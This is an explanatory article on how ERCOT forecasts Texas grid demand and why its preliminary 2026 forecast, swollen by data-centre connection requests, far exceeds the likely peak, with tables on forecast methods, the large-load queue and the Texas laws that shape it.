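# Data centre demand forecasts in Texas grid planning, and where the electricity would come from

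## The Texas grid and the size of the forecast gap

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is a non-profit company that runs the grid serving about 90% of the state's electricity demand. Each year it publishes a long-term forecast of load, the industry's word for demand, giving the highest demand it expects in each of the coming years. Planners use the forecast to decide which power lines Texas needs and to judge whether the state will run short of power plants. Demand grew slowly for most of this century, but developers have now asked to connect hundreds of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence, and a single site can draw as much power as a city.

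On 15 April 2026 ERCOT (2026) announced a preliminary forecast of about 367,790 megawatts (MW) for 2032, more than four times the grid's record demand. In the same announcement its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said "we believe this forecast to be higher than expected future load growth". By late July Vegas was telling a Texas Senate committee to expect roughly 175,000 MW that year, as Cobler reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (2026). The two figures differ by about 193,000 MW, which is more than double the grid's record demand.

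### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the amount used over time. Engineers measure large amounts of power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh). A data centre that draws 1 GW continuously uses 1 GWh every hour and 8,760 GWh in a year. By Cobler's rule of thumb, 1 MW covers 250 residential customers in peak hours, so the site draws as much power as about 250,000 homes on a hot afternoon.

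Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, and batteries can shift only a little energy from one part of the day to another. A grid with plenty of energy over the year can therefore still fail at six o'clock on an August evening, so planners care most about peak demand, the highest demand in a period.

Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, connects the two measures. ERCOT (2026) reported 51,550 GWh of generation and a peak of 91,134 MW for July 2026. Average generation over the month's 744 hours was therefore about 69,300 MW, which gives a load factor of 76%. The figure for a full year is lower because mild spring and autumn days lower the average. A data centre runs day and night, so its load factor is closer to 100%. If the 1 GW site averages 900 MW, its load factor is 90%.

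Confusing the two load factors can easily distort a forecast. Suppose an analyst knows that the site averages 900 MW and converts this to a peak using the grid's load factor of 76% instead of the site's own 90%. The result is 1,184 MW, although the site never draws more than 1,000 MW.

The hardest hour to supply is also no longer the hour of highest demand. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, which other plants and batteries have to supply, and the net peak is the hour when it is highest. On 22 July 2026 total demand peaked at about 6 pm. Solar farms were then still producing 28,712 MW, according to *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* by IEEFA, a research institute that favours renewable energy, so net load was at most about 62,400 MW. Two hours later the sun had gone and the wind was very weak, and net load reached a record 75,733 MW, according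 to *Another Record Bites the Dust* by Grid Status, a company that tracks grid data. Net load had therefore risen by at least 13 GW while total demand was falling.

A data centre that runs constantly adds its full gigawatt at both hours. It also adds a gigawatt on winter mornings, when net load can be very high even in Texas. The previous net load record, 68,398 MW, was set on a cold morning in February 2025. Modo Energy recorded another high net peak, 74.6 GW, on 26 August, after wind output had dropped below 2 GW at midday, so the July evening was not a one-off.

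### Who is responsible for what

ERCOT tells power plants how much to generate, runs the wholesale market in which generators sell their output, and produces the forecasts and planning studies. It owns no power plants or power lines. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator, oversees ERCOT, writes the market's rules and sets what the companies that own the lines may charge.

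Developers who want to connect a data centre first contact those line companies, the transmission providers, which pass the requests on to ERCOT. ERCOT combines them with its own projection of ordinary economic growth. In its April announcement, ERCOT put the threshold for a "large" customer at 75 MW. Vegas said large projects account for over 250,000 MW of the forecast demand, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

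Under a new rule, ERCOT can ask the PUCT to adjust the forecast if it has "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information" to support the change, according to the news site Texas Scorecard. It cannot remove requests it doubts on its own. Transmission providers know the projects best, but they earn a regulated return on the lines they build, so they lose little from an inflated forecast.

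Around 2002, Texas separated power generation from the business of running the lines in most of the ERCOT region. Private generators there now decide for themselves what to build and bear the loss if they are wrong. In many other states, one utility owns both the plants and the lines, has a legal duty to serve everyone in its territory, and recovers the cost of new plants from its customers with the regulator's approval. Texas's cooperatives and city-owned utilities, such as those in Austin and San Antonio, still own plants and serve their own customers, but they have no duty to supply the rest of the state.

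Unlike some other American grids, Texas has no capacity market, a safeguard that pays plant owners for promising to be available in a future year. ERCOT's market pays them mainly for the energy they deliver, with smaller payments for standby services. A plant that runs only a few days a year must earn most of its revenue from very high prices on those days, up to a cap of $5,000 per MWh.

These prices can disappear within a few years. At the August 2023 peak the wholesale price was nearly $2,400 per MWh, while in the peak hour in July 2026 it stayed below $30, according to an analyst at S&P Global, a market-data company. A 100 MW gas turbine running through the peak hour would have taken in about $240,000 in 2023 and less than $3,000 in 2026. New solar farms and batteries explain much of the fall. Anyone considering a new gas plant in 2026 therefore faced a forecast of enormous demand but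 almost the lowest summer peak prices in years.

Texas also cannot import much electricity from its neighbours. The ERCOT grid runs separately from the two large grids that cover the rest of the contiguous United States, which also keeps it largely outside federal regulation of electricity markets. The few converter stations that link it to other grids can together carry only a little over 1 GW, about as much as the data centre in the example above needs. The PUCT can set a reliability standard, ERCOT can warn of a shortage and the legislature can offer cheap loans, but neither they nor any private company has a duty to build the missing generating capacity.

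### How far apart the figures are

Sources give different figures for the July 2026 demand record. ERCOT's preliminary hourly value is 91,134 MW, which *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026), a note for the US Energy Information Administration, rounds to 91.1 GW. Cobler and Grid Status both give 91,308 MW, apparently measured over a shorter interval, and IEEFA gives 91,089 MW. The hourly value is the right one to compare with the 2023 record, which it exceeds by 6.6%.

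No later peak that summer beat the one on 22 July, which IEEFA's analysis, published in November, still lists as the record. *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* (Mey, 2026) reported that demand averaged 74.5 GW over the week ending 22 August, the highest weekly average so far. Since December 2025 ERCOT has left battery charging out of its public demand figures, and Grid Status calculates that with charging included, demand was higher on 30 July than on 22 July. Leaving charging out makes sense for planning, because battery owners charge when power is cheap and can stop when it is scarce, but it complicates comparisons with earlier years.

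| Peak demand | MW | Rise from 91,308 MW | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 10 August 2023 | 85,508 | – | – |
| Record of 22 July 2026 (hourly value: 91,134) | 91,308 | – | – |
| 2032, ERCOT's chief executive, July 2026 | about 175,000 | about 84 GW | about 11% |
| 2032, preliminary forecast, April 2026 | 367,790 | about 276 GW | about 26% |

The growth rates are compound annual rates over six years. For example, 175,000 divided by 91,308 is 1.92, and the sixth root of 1.92 is about 1.11. Starting from the hourly value changes each rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

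Both rates are far above the grid's past growth. The record peaks listed in ERCOT (2025) rose from 57,606 MW in 2000 to 85,508 MW in 2023, or 1.7% a year. From 2023 to 2026 the rate was about 2%. The peak rose by 28 GW over those first 23 years. The lower projection for 2032 implies three times that increase in six years, and the higher one implies ten times.

Past demand growth is not enough to judge the projections by, because it came from people, shops and factories arriving a few megawatts at a time. A single data centre can now noticeably raise demand across a whole region. Grid Status found that demand in ERCOT's West region had "skyrocketed" after part of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene came into use. Past growth does still show how much of either projection depends on customers who are not there yet.

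The timing of the growth in the preliminary forecast is odder than the final total. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) shows demand reaching 278,003 MW as early as 2029. From the July record, peak demand would have to grow by about 45% a year for three years and then slow to about 10%. About 187 GW of new demand would have to be running by the summer of 2029, when many of the lines and power plants to serve it would still be unbuilt. According to Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection will have no matching generation by 2030. Because data centres cannot draw power that nobody generates, developers' requests are a poor guide to how much demand the grid will serve.

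ERCOT's forecasts for the months just ahead are much more accurate. In April it expected a summer 2026 peak of between 90,500 and 98,000 MW, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. In June an ERCOT vice president told its directors to expect around 92,200 MW, according to Axios' *Texas grid braces for record summer demand* (2026). Actual peak hourly demand was about 1% lower. A few weeks before summer, ERCOT can forecast demand from customers who are already connected fairly well, but the dispute over 2032 is about buildings that mostly do not exist yet.

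### What depends on the forecast

ERCOT uses the long-term forecast in transmission planning, where engineers add the expected demand to a model of the grid and look for lines that would overload. It also uses the forecast to study whether supply will be adequate, including in the Capacity, Demand and Reserves report (CDR), which compares future supply with forecast demand. Investors in power plants read the same figures but don't have to accept them.

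Problems with the 2026 forecast soon disrupted this other work. According to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), ERCOT decided not to publish the CDR due in May because nobody yet knew which large loads would meet the new connection rules. ERCOT (2026) explained in its June newsletter that the PUCT had also agreed that ERCOT's planners would spend their time better on Batch Zero, the grid operator's first joint study of large-load requests, than on the usual regional transmission plan. In July, ERCOT (2026) told a market committee that the first submission for a national reliability assessment would contain a "placeholder" consisting of the base forecast plus the large loads from the previous year's adjusted forecast.

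Batch Zero was meant to supply the replacement. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data centre connections. ERCOT set out to audit hundreds of proposals by 10 December, and officials warned that the official forecast and the reliability assessment might also be delayed, Utility Dive reported.

A forecast that is too high leads to transmission lines that few customers use. In July 2026 ERCOT counted about $55.5 billion of transmission projects in engineering, routing, licensing or construction. Texas spreads most of the cost of its lines over all customers, so households and businesses keep paying for a line even if the data centre that justified it never opens. With surplus power plants, the owners take the loss because extra supply pushes prices down, and their customers may even gain for a while. But if investors stop believing a forecast, they may ignore a real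 shortage.

If the forecast is too low, prices usually rise first. At the cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour, one hour of demand at the July 2026 level would be worth about $456 million, compared with less than $3 million at $30. Existing contracts protect most customers from the immediate increase, but their next contracts will be more expensive. In a worse shortage, operators have to cut customers off. They did so during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, and the state's official count attributed 246 deaths to the storm and the blackouts. Frozen plants and failing gas supplies caused that shortage, and a better long-range demand forecast would not have prevented it, but it is why few Texas officials want to risk a forecast that is too low.

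Underestimating demand also delays data centres. Developers who miss the first batch may have to wait years for more lines, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that a similar delay, caused by the governor's audit, could hold up 49.8 GW of data centre demand and cost the projects up to $15 billion, as Patel reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). That is up to about $300 million per gigawatt.

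## Forecasting demand without the new data centres

ERCOT's base forecast covers ordinary growth from homes, shops, factories and electric cars, minus the output of rooftop solar panels. It also includes large customers already in operation. Many of these are cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses of computers to earn digital coins, so the base forecast does not entirely exclude data centres.

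In April 2026, the base forecast for 2032 was 111,318 MW, or 30% of the preliminary total of 367,790 MW. Almost all of the argument is about the other 70%. In May, ERCOT offered the PUCT two ways to correct the total, which *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) described to ERCOT's directors. Both adjust only the forecast for large loads, so any error in the base forecast would remain in the official forecast.

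### From houses and jobs to hourly demand

ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) first projects the number of premises, or metered customer sites. It divides the grid into eight weather zones and relates the number of homes, businesses and industrial sites in each zone to its housing stock, population and employment. Moody's supplies the county-level economic forecasts. The models are autoregressive, so part of one period's error carries over into the next. If a zone has recently had more premises than its economy would suggest, the forecast keeps some of that surplus for a while.

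The second step turns customers into megawatts. For each zone, ERCOT fits a regression to past hourly demand. In general form it is:

D = a + b·N + c₁·T + c₂·T² + c₃·T³ + K + X + e

D is demand in the zone in a given hour, and a is a constant. N is the number of premises, so b is the demand that one more premise adds. T is temperature. Its square and cube let the curve bend, because Texans use more electricity in both very hot and very cold weather. ERCOT also tries temperatures from earlier hours, since a house that has been hot all day needs more cooling. K stands for the effects of the month, day of the week and hour. X stands for interactions between terms. For example, one more degree affects demand more at 5 pm than at 4 am. The last term, e, is the demand the model doesn't explain. ERCOT uses a different set of terms for each zone.

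To choose between models, ERCOT fits them to a random 60% of the data from January 2019 to May 2024, compares them on another 30%, and keeps 10% for a final check. This is an easy test, because a model fitted to demand at 3 pm and 5 pm on an August afternoon will probably do well at 4 pm. Fitting the model to data up to 2022 and testing it on 2023 would be much closer to the real task of forecasting future demand.

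ERCOT also assumes that the efficiency of buildings and appliances will not change significantly. Customer counts are a poor guide to demand where a few meters can account for very large loads. In the Far West zone, home to much of the state's oil industry, peak demand nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, based on growth rates in *ERCOT Historical Overview of Loads, Generation and Market Impacts* (Hanson, 2026).

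### Choosing the weather

Future weather is unknown, so ERCOT runs the model with the actual weather of each year from 2008 to 2024. This produces seventeen forecasts for each future year, all assuming the same customers. For summer 2025, the forecast peak ranged from 78,594 MW with 2021 weather to 85,006 MW with 2011 weather, a difference of about 8% due only to weather and the calendar.

ERCOT combines the seventeen versions by ranking the hours in each from highest to lowest and averaging the values that share a rank. This preserves the peaks, which averaging date by date would flatten. Suppose three versions each reach 90 GW on one day, on different dates, and 80 GW on all other days. Averaging by date gives a peak of 83.3 GW, while averaging by rank gives 90 GW. ERCOT then puts the averaged values back into a calendar, following the order of high and low hours in a real year.

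The choice of calendar matters because the eight zones rarely peak together. In 2025 the zones' separate peaks added up to 89,812 MW, 7% more than the grid's peak, according to Hanson's figures. For the 2025 forecast, ERCOT used the 2008 calendar, in which the zones came closest to peaking together. It called the result the 50th percentile, or typical, forecast, but using the 2008 calendar pushes the figure towards the high end.

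For an extreme case, ERCOT takes the 90th percentile of the seventeen peaks in each zone instead of the average. An engineer needs that number to check whether one zone's lines can cope on a very hot day. Adding up the figures for all eight zones would give a statewide peak expected in fewer than one summer in ten, because extreme heat seldom reaches every zone at the same time. In the Far West, where demand hardly follows the weather, ERCOT uses Moody's high-growth economic scenario for the extreme case.

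The ranking of mild and extreme years depends on the season. The weather of 2021 gave the lowest summer peak in the 2025 forecast, but in ERCOT's *Update for 2026 Economic Study* (2026), which looks for power lines that would lower costs, it gives the highest annual peak of any year tested, 94,383 MW, probably because of Winter Storm Uri that February. ERCOT chose 2013 as the typical year for this study, whereas its 2026 base forecast uses 2022. The two years give almost the same peak in the study, but annual demand is nearly 3% higher with the weather of 2022, so the choice matters more for estimates of energy or fuel use than for estimates of the peak.

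Woodfin (2026) told ERCOT's directors in *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* that a "normal" summer is now as hot as the twelfth hottest since 1895.

### Adding vehicles and subtracting rooftop solar

ERCOT forecasts electric vehicle charging separately because past demand includes so little of it. It takes the state's vehicle registrations by weight class, projects how fast owners will switch to electric vehicles, and assigns the vehicles to local substations with a charging pattern for each season. In the 2025 forecast, peak charging rises from 474 MW in 2025 to 1,130 MW in 2028 and 2,641 MW in 2031, or about 33% a year.

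These are the highest values for charging, whenever they occur. Adding 2,641 MW to an afternoon peak would be wrong if most drivers plug in at night, so the sum has to run hour by hour:

Base forecast = demand from the regression + vehicle charging + miners' demand − rooftop solar output

A forecast can also count rooftop solar twice, because a household's meter records only what it takes from the grid after its panels have covered part of its use. Suppose customers used 80,000 MW in some past hour and panels supplied 1,000 MW of it, so recorded demand was 79,000 MW. If panels are expected to supply 1,500 MW in the same hour next year, and nothing else changes, the forecast should be 78,500 MW. Subtracting 1,500 MW from the recorded 79,000 MW gives 77,500 MW, which counts the first 1,000 MW of solar twice. ERCOT avoids this by adding past solar output back to demand before fitting the model.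 It describes no matching step for electric vehicles, whose charging was already part of recorded demand, but with a 2025 charging peak of only 474 MW, any double counting must be small.

How much the panels help depends on the hour. In the 2025 forecast, they supply 2,315 MW at the summer peak of 2029, or 62% of their highest output that year. In 2030 there are many more panels, but they supply only 2,083 MW at the peak, or 44% of that year's highest output. A shift in the peak towards sunset would produce such a drop.

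ERCOT's account of that move is confusing. The 2025 document says that the summer peak shifts from 5 pm to 10 pm starting in 2028, but its solar table still counts 1,773 MW of solar output at that year's peak, when it would be dark. ERCOT's December 2025 forecasts keep the peak at 5 pm through 2030 and put the net peak at 9 pm. They are reproduced in *NERC and ERCOT Reliability Reports* (2026) by Texas RE, which monitors reliability in the ERCOT region. (The hours are in standard time, so 5 pm is 6 pm on Texas clocks in summer.) According to *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026), the 2026 update also changes the net peak hour starting in 2028. ERCOT may simply have confused the two peaks in the 2025 document. Its forecast demand for 2028 is 120,875 MW at 5 pm and 108,314 MW at 9 pm, a difference of more than 12 GW.

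In the 2026 update, ERCOT also forecasts less from rooftop solar than before, because it now expects slower installation and lower output. That raises the forecast for daytime demand and leaves the late-evening forecast unchanged.

### Customers who switch off at the peak

A large customer in Texas can save a lot of money by using very little electricity for a total of one hour a year. Its transmission charges for the next year depend on its demand during the 15-minute interval in each of June, July, August and September when demand on the whole grid is highest. These four intervals are called the four coincident peaks, or 4CP. If a factory that normally draws 100 MW drops to 20 MW in all four, it cuts the demand used to calculate its charges by 80%, even if it runs at full power for the rest of the year.

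Nobody knows which interval will count until the month is over, so customers cut their electricity use on every day that looks likely. Enverus, a company that sells warnings of these peaks, issued nine in July 2026, including one for 22 July, the day that counted.

Cryptocurrency miners have a second reason to switch off. Mining pays only while the coins are worth more than the electricity, and a miner can stop within minutes without spoiling a product. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT counted about 3,700 MW of such flexible customers. It assumed that from June to September they would cut their use to 50% of normal in the hours of peak demand and to 15% around the net peak. That leaves 1,850 MW in the afternoon and 555 MW in the evening.

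Miners cut their demand by much more than the assumed 50% on the afternoon of the 2025 peak. Demand reached 83,878 MW on 18 August. Woodfin and Collins (2025) estimated in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review* that miners had reduced it by 3,151 MW and other customers avoiding 4CP charges by 1,501 MW. Without these cuts, the peak would have been 88,530 MW. If miners' normal demand was still about 3,700 MW, they had switched off 85% of it, and the 50% assumption would have put the peak about 1,300 MW too high. For 2026, ERCOT has replaced the fixed percentages with a response that varies with grid conditions, as Hanson and colleagues describe.

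The labels on these cuts can cause another kind of double counting. In the 2026 outlook, Woodfin describes about 4,300 MW of the previous summer's response as "4CP", nearly three times the 1,501 MW in the earlier review. The larger figure presumably includes miners, who often respond to charges and prices on the same afternoon. If so, adding the miners' 3,151 MW to it would count most of their response twice.

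ERCOT now publishes a range for its base forecast, which is 3.1 to 3.3 GW higher in each year from 2026 to 2031 if nobody responds to 4CP. A change in how Texas charges for transmission could so add about 3 GW to the summer peak even with no new customers. The deduction for 4CP response applies only in the afternoon. ERCOT concluded in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) that 4CP produces large cuts in demand at summer peaks but not at net peaks.

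### The 2026 base forecast and the record so far

Vegas (2026), in *CEO Update*, gave ERCOT's directors these figures in April:

| Year | Base forecast (MW) | Rise from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 98,087 | – |
| 2027 | 100,855 | 2.8% |
| 2028 | 102,420 | 1.6% |
| 2029 | 105,383 | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 107,287 | 1.8% |
| 2031 | 108,023 | 0.7% |
| 2032 | 111,318 | 3.1% |

The average growth of 2.1% a year is close to what Texas has seen since 2000. The starting point is harder to justify, because even the record peak of July 2026 was about 7 GW below it. One possible reason is that the April figures include the "capacity" of large customers already operating, which may be more than they use. In the July update, ERCOT lowered the 2026 value to match the typical case in its monthly outlook, a separate forecast made shortly beforehand. If ERCOT also subtracted the same 7 GW from every later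 year, the base for 2032 would be about 104 GW.

Other forecasts for the same summer were far too low. Texas RE's *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) lists the typical and one-in-ten forecasts as they stood each April. The table adds the July 2026 peak and the errors.

| Summer | Typical forecast (MW) | One-in-ten forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Actual compared with typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
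| 2023 | 82,307 | 85,696 | 85,508 | +3.9% |
| 2024 | 84,818 | 85,751 | 85,245 | +0.5% |
| 2025 | 85,151 | 91,346 | 83,876 | −1.5% |
| 2026 | 83,224 | 90,387 | 91,134 | +9.5% |

In April 2026, two forecasts for the coming summer differed by almost 15 GW, and actual demand fell between them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, had cut the typical forecast in the table by 1.9 GW from the year before. It did so because updated models better reflected how large computing loads behave at the peak, according to Developments Today's *Flexible demand is becoming a grid resource*. Demand then exceeded even the one-in-ten forecast.

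Heat was part of the reason for the high demand of late July and August, which the US Energy Information Administration attributed to "sustained high temperatures", according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). But *ERCOT Battery-Adjusted Net Load* (Energy GPS, 2026) reports that demand in June was also well above earlier years at all hours of the day, even though there was no extreme heat. The June increase therefore looks more like the result of new customers than of air conditioning.

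This growth had been hidden because the grid's peak demand fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025. The sum of the zones' separate peaks rose each year, from 88,270 MW in 2023 to 89,812 MW in 2025. Hanson attributes the widening gap between the two measures to miners and oil and gas companies, who cut their use when the whole grid peaks. The summer of 2025 was also mild and wet. Earlier ERCOT forecasts that left out large loads had been too low for a few years. Hanson attributes this to the recovery from the pandemic, new miners, growth in oil and gas, and the heat of 2023.

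Even ERCOT's June 2026 forecast of 92,211 MW, about 1% above the actual peak, may have been less accurate than it looks. Woodfin started from the 2025 peak of 83,679 MW, listed about 2,200 MW of new large loads, and said ERCOT would add back the 4,300 MW that customers had cut in 2025. The remaining 2,000 MW or so of the forecast is a plausible allowance for hotter weather, so ERCOT was probably forecasting demand before any such cuts. If customers cut as much in July 2026 as they had the summer before, demand without those cuts would have been about 95,400 MW, and the forecast was more than 3% too low.

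## Adding data centres to the forecast

In the preliminary 2026 forecast, about 256 GW of the demand in 2032 comes from customers who have asked for power but are not using any yet. ERCOT takes the base forecast and adds the demand that transmission providers report. It has no model that predicts how many data centres Texas will get, so the total depends mostly on what developers request and which requests the law requires ERCOT to count.

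### From the developer to the forecast

Suppose a developer plans a data centre that will draw 200 MW in 2028, 600 MW in 2029 and 1,000 MW from 2030. The developer applies to the transmission provider that owns the nearby lines, and the provider's engineers check whether the site would overload any of those lines and whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. Until July 2026, transmission providers studied each large customer separately and sent each study to ERCOT for approval, as ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes. ERCOT must also approve an energization request, listed on its *Large Load Integration* web page, before the finished site can draw power.

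The forecast is a separate process. Each year ERCOT asks the transmission providers for a list of the large and medium-sized customers they expect. A provider can put the 1 GW site on this list before ERCOT has seen any study of it. The site then raises the forecast by 200 MW in 2028, 600 MW in 2029 and 1,000 MW in every later year.

ERCOT's role in the study process is quite new. Before 2022, large customers dealt only with their local utility, according to slides that Vegas showed ERCOT's directors in April 2026. ERCOT then introduced an interim review for customers due to connect within about two years, and in 2025 it introduced a single study process for all large customers, whatever their connection date. The rules suited 40 to 50 large loads at a time, but 225 new requests arrived in a single year, according to *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*,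 a summary by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink. Each study also assumes a particular set of neighbouring projects, so engineers may have to start again when someone proposes another gigawatt of demand nearby. In December 2025 ERCOT announced that it had hired the consultancy McKinsey to help improve the process.

### Signed contracts and officer letters

Sierra Club explains that the forecast has separate components for large loads with contracts and large loads with officer letters. A contract is between the developer and the transmission provider, and the developer usually has to put up money, some of which it can lose by walking away. In an officer letter, an executive of the transmission provider attests that a customer without a contract is expected to connect. The letter doesn't bind the developer, and the transmission provider earns a return on any lines it builds for the project.

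Suppose the developer of the 1 GW site has signed a contract for only the first 200 MW, and an officer letter covers the rest. A forecast based only on contracts would show 200 MW in 2030, while one that also counts the letter would show 1,000 MW. Counting only contracts would also be a mistake, because a high-voltage line can take much longer to build than a data centre, and planners who wait for signed contracts will often start too late.

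The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 5066* (2023) dealt with this problem, particularly in the Permian Basin oil fields of West Texas. When the PUCT considers whether a new line is needed for reliability, it must now consider customers who are still seeking a connection. These include "load for which the electric utility has yet to sign an interconnection agreement", and the utility determines the size of that load. The law also cut the PUCT's deadline for deciding on a new line from a year to 180 days. The Senate passed it by 31 votes to 0.

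ERCOT's description of the law is broader than the text. ERCOT (2025) wrote that the law requires it to include the transmission providers' forecasts of large customers in its own forecasting. But the passage on unsigned load is about the PUCT's decisions on power lines, and ERCOT's duties under the law concern plans for regions that don't have enough lines. The law doesn't mention the CDR or a statewide forecast. ERCOT first included the additional load in the May 2024 CDR as one scenario, and later made that scenario the main forecast. The law was meant to get lines built faster, but it also changed the official view of whether Texas will have enough power plants.

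### Senate Bill 6 and the forecasting rule

By 2025 legislators were more worried about projects that might never open. In Senate Bill 6, the Texas Legislature told the PUCT to set connection standards that would limit "stranded infrastructure costs", the cost of lines that go mostly unused. Developers of large loads must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a first study, provide financial security and disclose duplicate requests.

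The law also required criteria for deciding which large loads ERCOT may count. The PUCT put these in a new rule, 16 Texas Administrative Code section 25.370. According to Lloyd Gosselink's *Now What?*, the commission approved a proposal for publication in September 2025 and received comments in October. In slides from that month, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) said it wanted to exclude "phantom" load. A customer's load would count if the customer had a signed agreement, or if an officer letter was supported by, for example, financial commitments, evidence of site control and disclosure of duplicate requests.

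This test looks fairly strict, so it is surprising that 243 GW of large loads passed it within months. This is probably partly because the forecasting rule came before the standards that would make weak applications expensive. Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* reports that the PUCT voted to publish a draft of those standards only on 12 March 2026. By the beginning of April the queue already exceeded 410 GW, so most of the developers in it had applied before the new financial requirements were in force.

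The criteria ERCOT actually used may also have been loose. In its May 2026 notice, ERCOT said that utilities had reported their loads under a compliance plan for that year's transmission planning, and that the industry had examined the plan's criteria less closely than those for Batch Zero. ERCOT had tried to be stricter before, but regulators declined its request to leave certain loads without agreements out of its forecasts until it had refined its method, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT, PUC Refining Future Load Projections*.

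### The forecast by year and type of load

The table breaks down the new demand in the preliminary forecast, using the figures Vegas presented. All values except those in the last column are in MW, and the total includes the base forecast.

| Year | New data centres | New cryptocurrency mining | New industry, oil and gas | Remainder | Total forecast | Data centres' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
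| 2026 | 7,401 | 2,475 | 1,567 | 2,841 | 112,371 | 7% |
| 2027 | 39,719 | 3,518 | 2,294 | 6,496 | 152,882 | 26% |
| 2028 | 99,350 | 5,611 | 3,455 | 10,543 | 221,379 | 45% |
| 2029 | 149,258 | 7,126 | 4,276 | 11,960 | 278,003 | 54% |
| 2030 | 186,958 | 7,676 | 4,908 | 12,821 | 319,650 | 58% |
| 2031 | 211,624 | 8,576 | 5,266 | 13,226 | 346,715 | 61% |
| 2032 | 228,420 | 9,076 | 5,503 | 13,473 | 367,790 | 62% |

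The remainder is the total minus the base forecast and all large loads. It presumably consists of medium-sized customers (25 to 74.9 MW), which ERCOT also counted. Data centres make up 94% of the 242,999 MW of new large loads in 2032. They alone would need two and a half times the whole grid's record demand of July 2026.

ERCOT seems to have added the large loads without any discount, because in every year the total forecast exceeds the base forecast by more than the large loads combined. This assumes that every site opens on time and draws all the power its developer requested when the rest of Texas peaks. That is clearly wrong for the miners. Existing miners switched off about 85% of their normal demand at the 2025 peak. If the new ones did the same, they would add about 1.4 GW to the 2032 peak instead of 9.1 GW.

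The table also shows why most of the growth comes before 2030. New data centres add almost 60 GW in 2028 but only 17 GW in 2032, because developers tend to ask for power within the next few years. When ERCOT reviewed the queue for the PUCT in October 2025, most projects had target start dates no later than the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Nothing about the market suggests that building will slow down as much as the forecast implies, so its later years may leave out projects that nobody has proposed yet, even though the total is far too high.

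### Objections from ERCOT and the commissioners

On the day it filed the forecast, ERCOT said in its news release that the figure was "not a prediction of what will be built". Its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the PUCT that ERCOT "has concerns with using the preliminary load forecast values" in any study of supply or transmission, Utility Dive reported.

The commissioners discussed the forecast two days later, on 17 April. Courtney Hjaltman called ERCOT's long-term forecast "the backbone of so much of what we do here" and said the commission's decisions depended on the forecast's accuracy, according to the Texas Tribune. The chair, Thomas Gleeson, wanted to refine the number into "something that's more usable".

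Outside observers disagreed about how to interpret the forecast. Eli Rubin, an analyst at EBW Analytics Group, wrote that tripling the peak within three years was "all but physically impossible", according to Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak*. In Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026), Ed Hirs of the University of Houston took the forecast as a signal that the grid needs huge investment, which is hard to reconcile with ERCOT's warning against using the figures for planning. Patricia Zavala, who runs the non-profit PowerHouse Texas, called the forecast "a high-end planning scenario". That is too generous if Rubin is right about the 2029 figure, because a high-end scenario should at least be possible.

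The summer of 2026 was an early test of the method, and the July peak was about 21 GW below the preliminary forecast for that year. The base forecast was about 7 GW too high, and the other 14 GW was expected demand from new large and medium-sized customers that hadn't appeared by then. Some of these customers may have planned to open in the autumn, so part of the 14 GW may reflect timing rather than a flaw in the method.

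### What the queue contains

The large-load queue is a longer list than the one behind the forecast. In April 2026 it held 445.8 GW of requests for the years up to 2033, and ERCOT divided them into five stages:

| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
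| Observed in use | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The label "no studies submitted" is slightly misleading because the category also includes power that ERCOT did not approve after reviewing a study, according to the definitions in ERCOT (2026), an overview of June operations. If the developer of the 1 GW site submits a study and ERCOT approves 600 MW, the other 400 MW goes back into "no studies submitted" until somebody finds a way to connect it or the developer gives up.

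The 5.9 GW observed in use is also higher than the sites' combined demand at any one time, because ERCOT adds up the most each site has ever drawn, and the sites reached those peaks on different days. The sum of each site's highest demand in June 2026 alone was 3,966 MW. Both figures include cryptocurrency miners and other large customers as well as data centres.

ERCOT knew little about much of the demand it had to include in the forecast. The three middle stages of the queue in the table add up to about 119 GW, excluding sites already in use, which belong to the base forecast. The forecast contains 243 GW of new large loads in 2032, so at least 124 GW, about half, must have come from projects for which ERCOT had no study or had not approved the full amount.

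### How the queue grew

ERCOT's large-load queue was 38.1 GW in September 2022, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that collects the totals from ERCOT's slides. The queue reached 63 GW at the end of 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Data centres made up about 77% of the November 2025 total.

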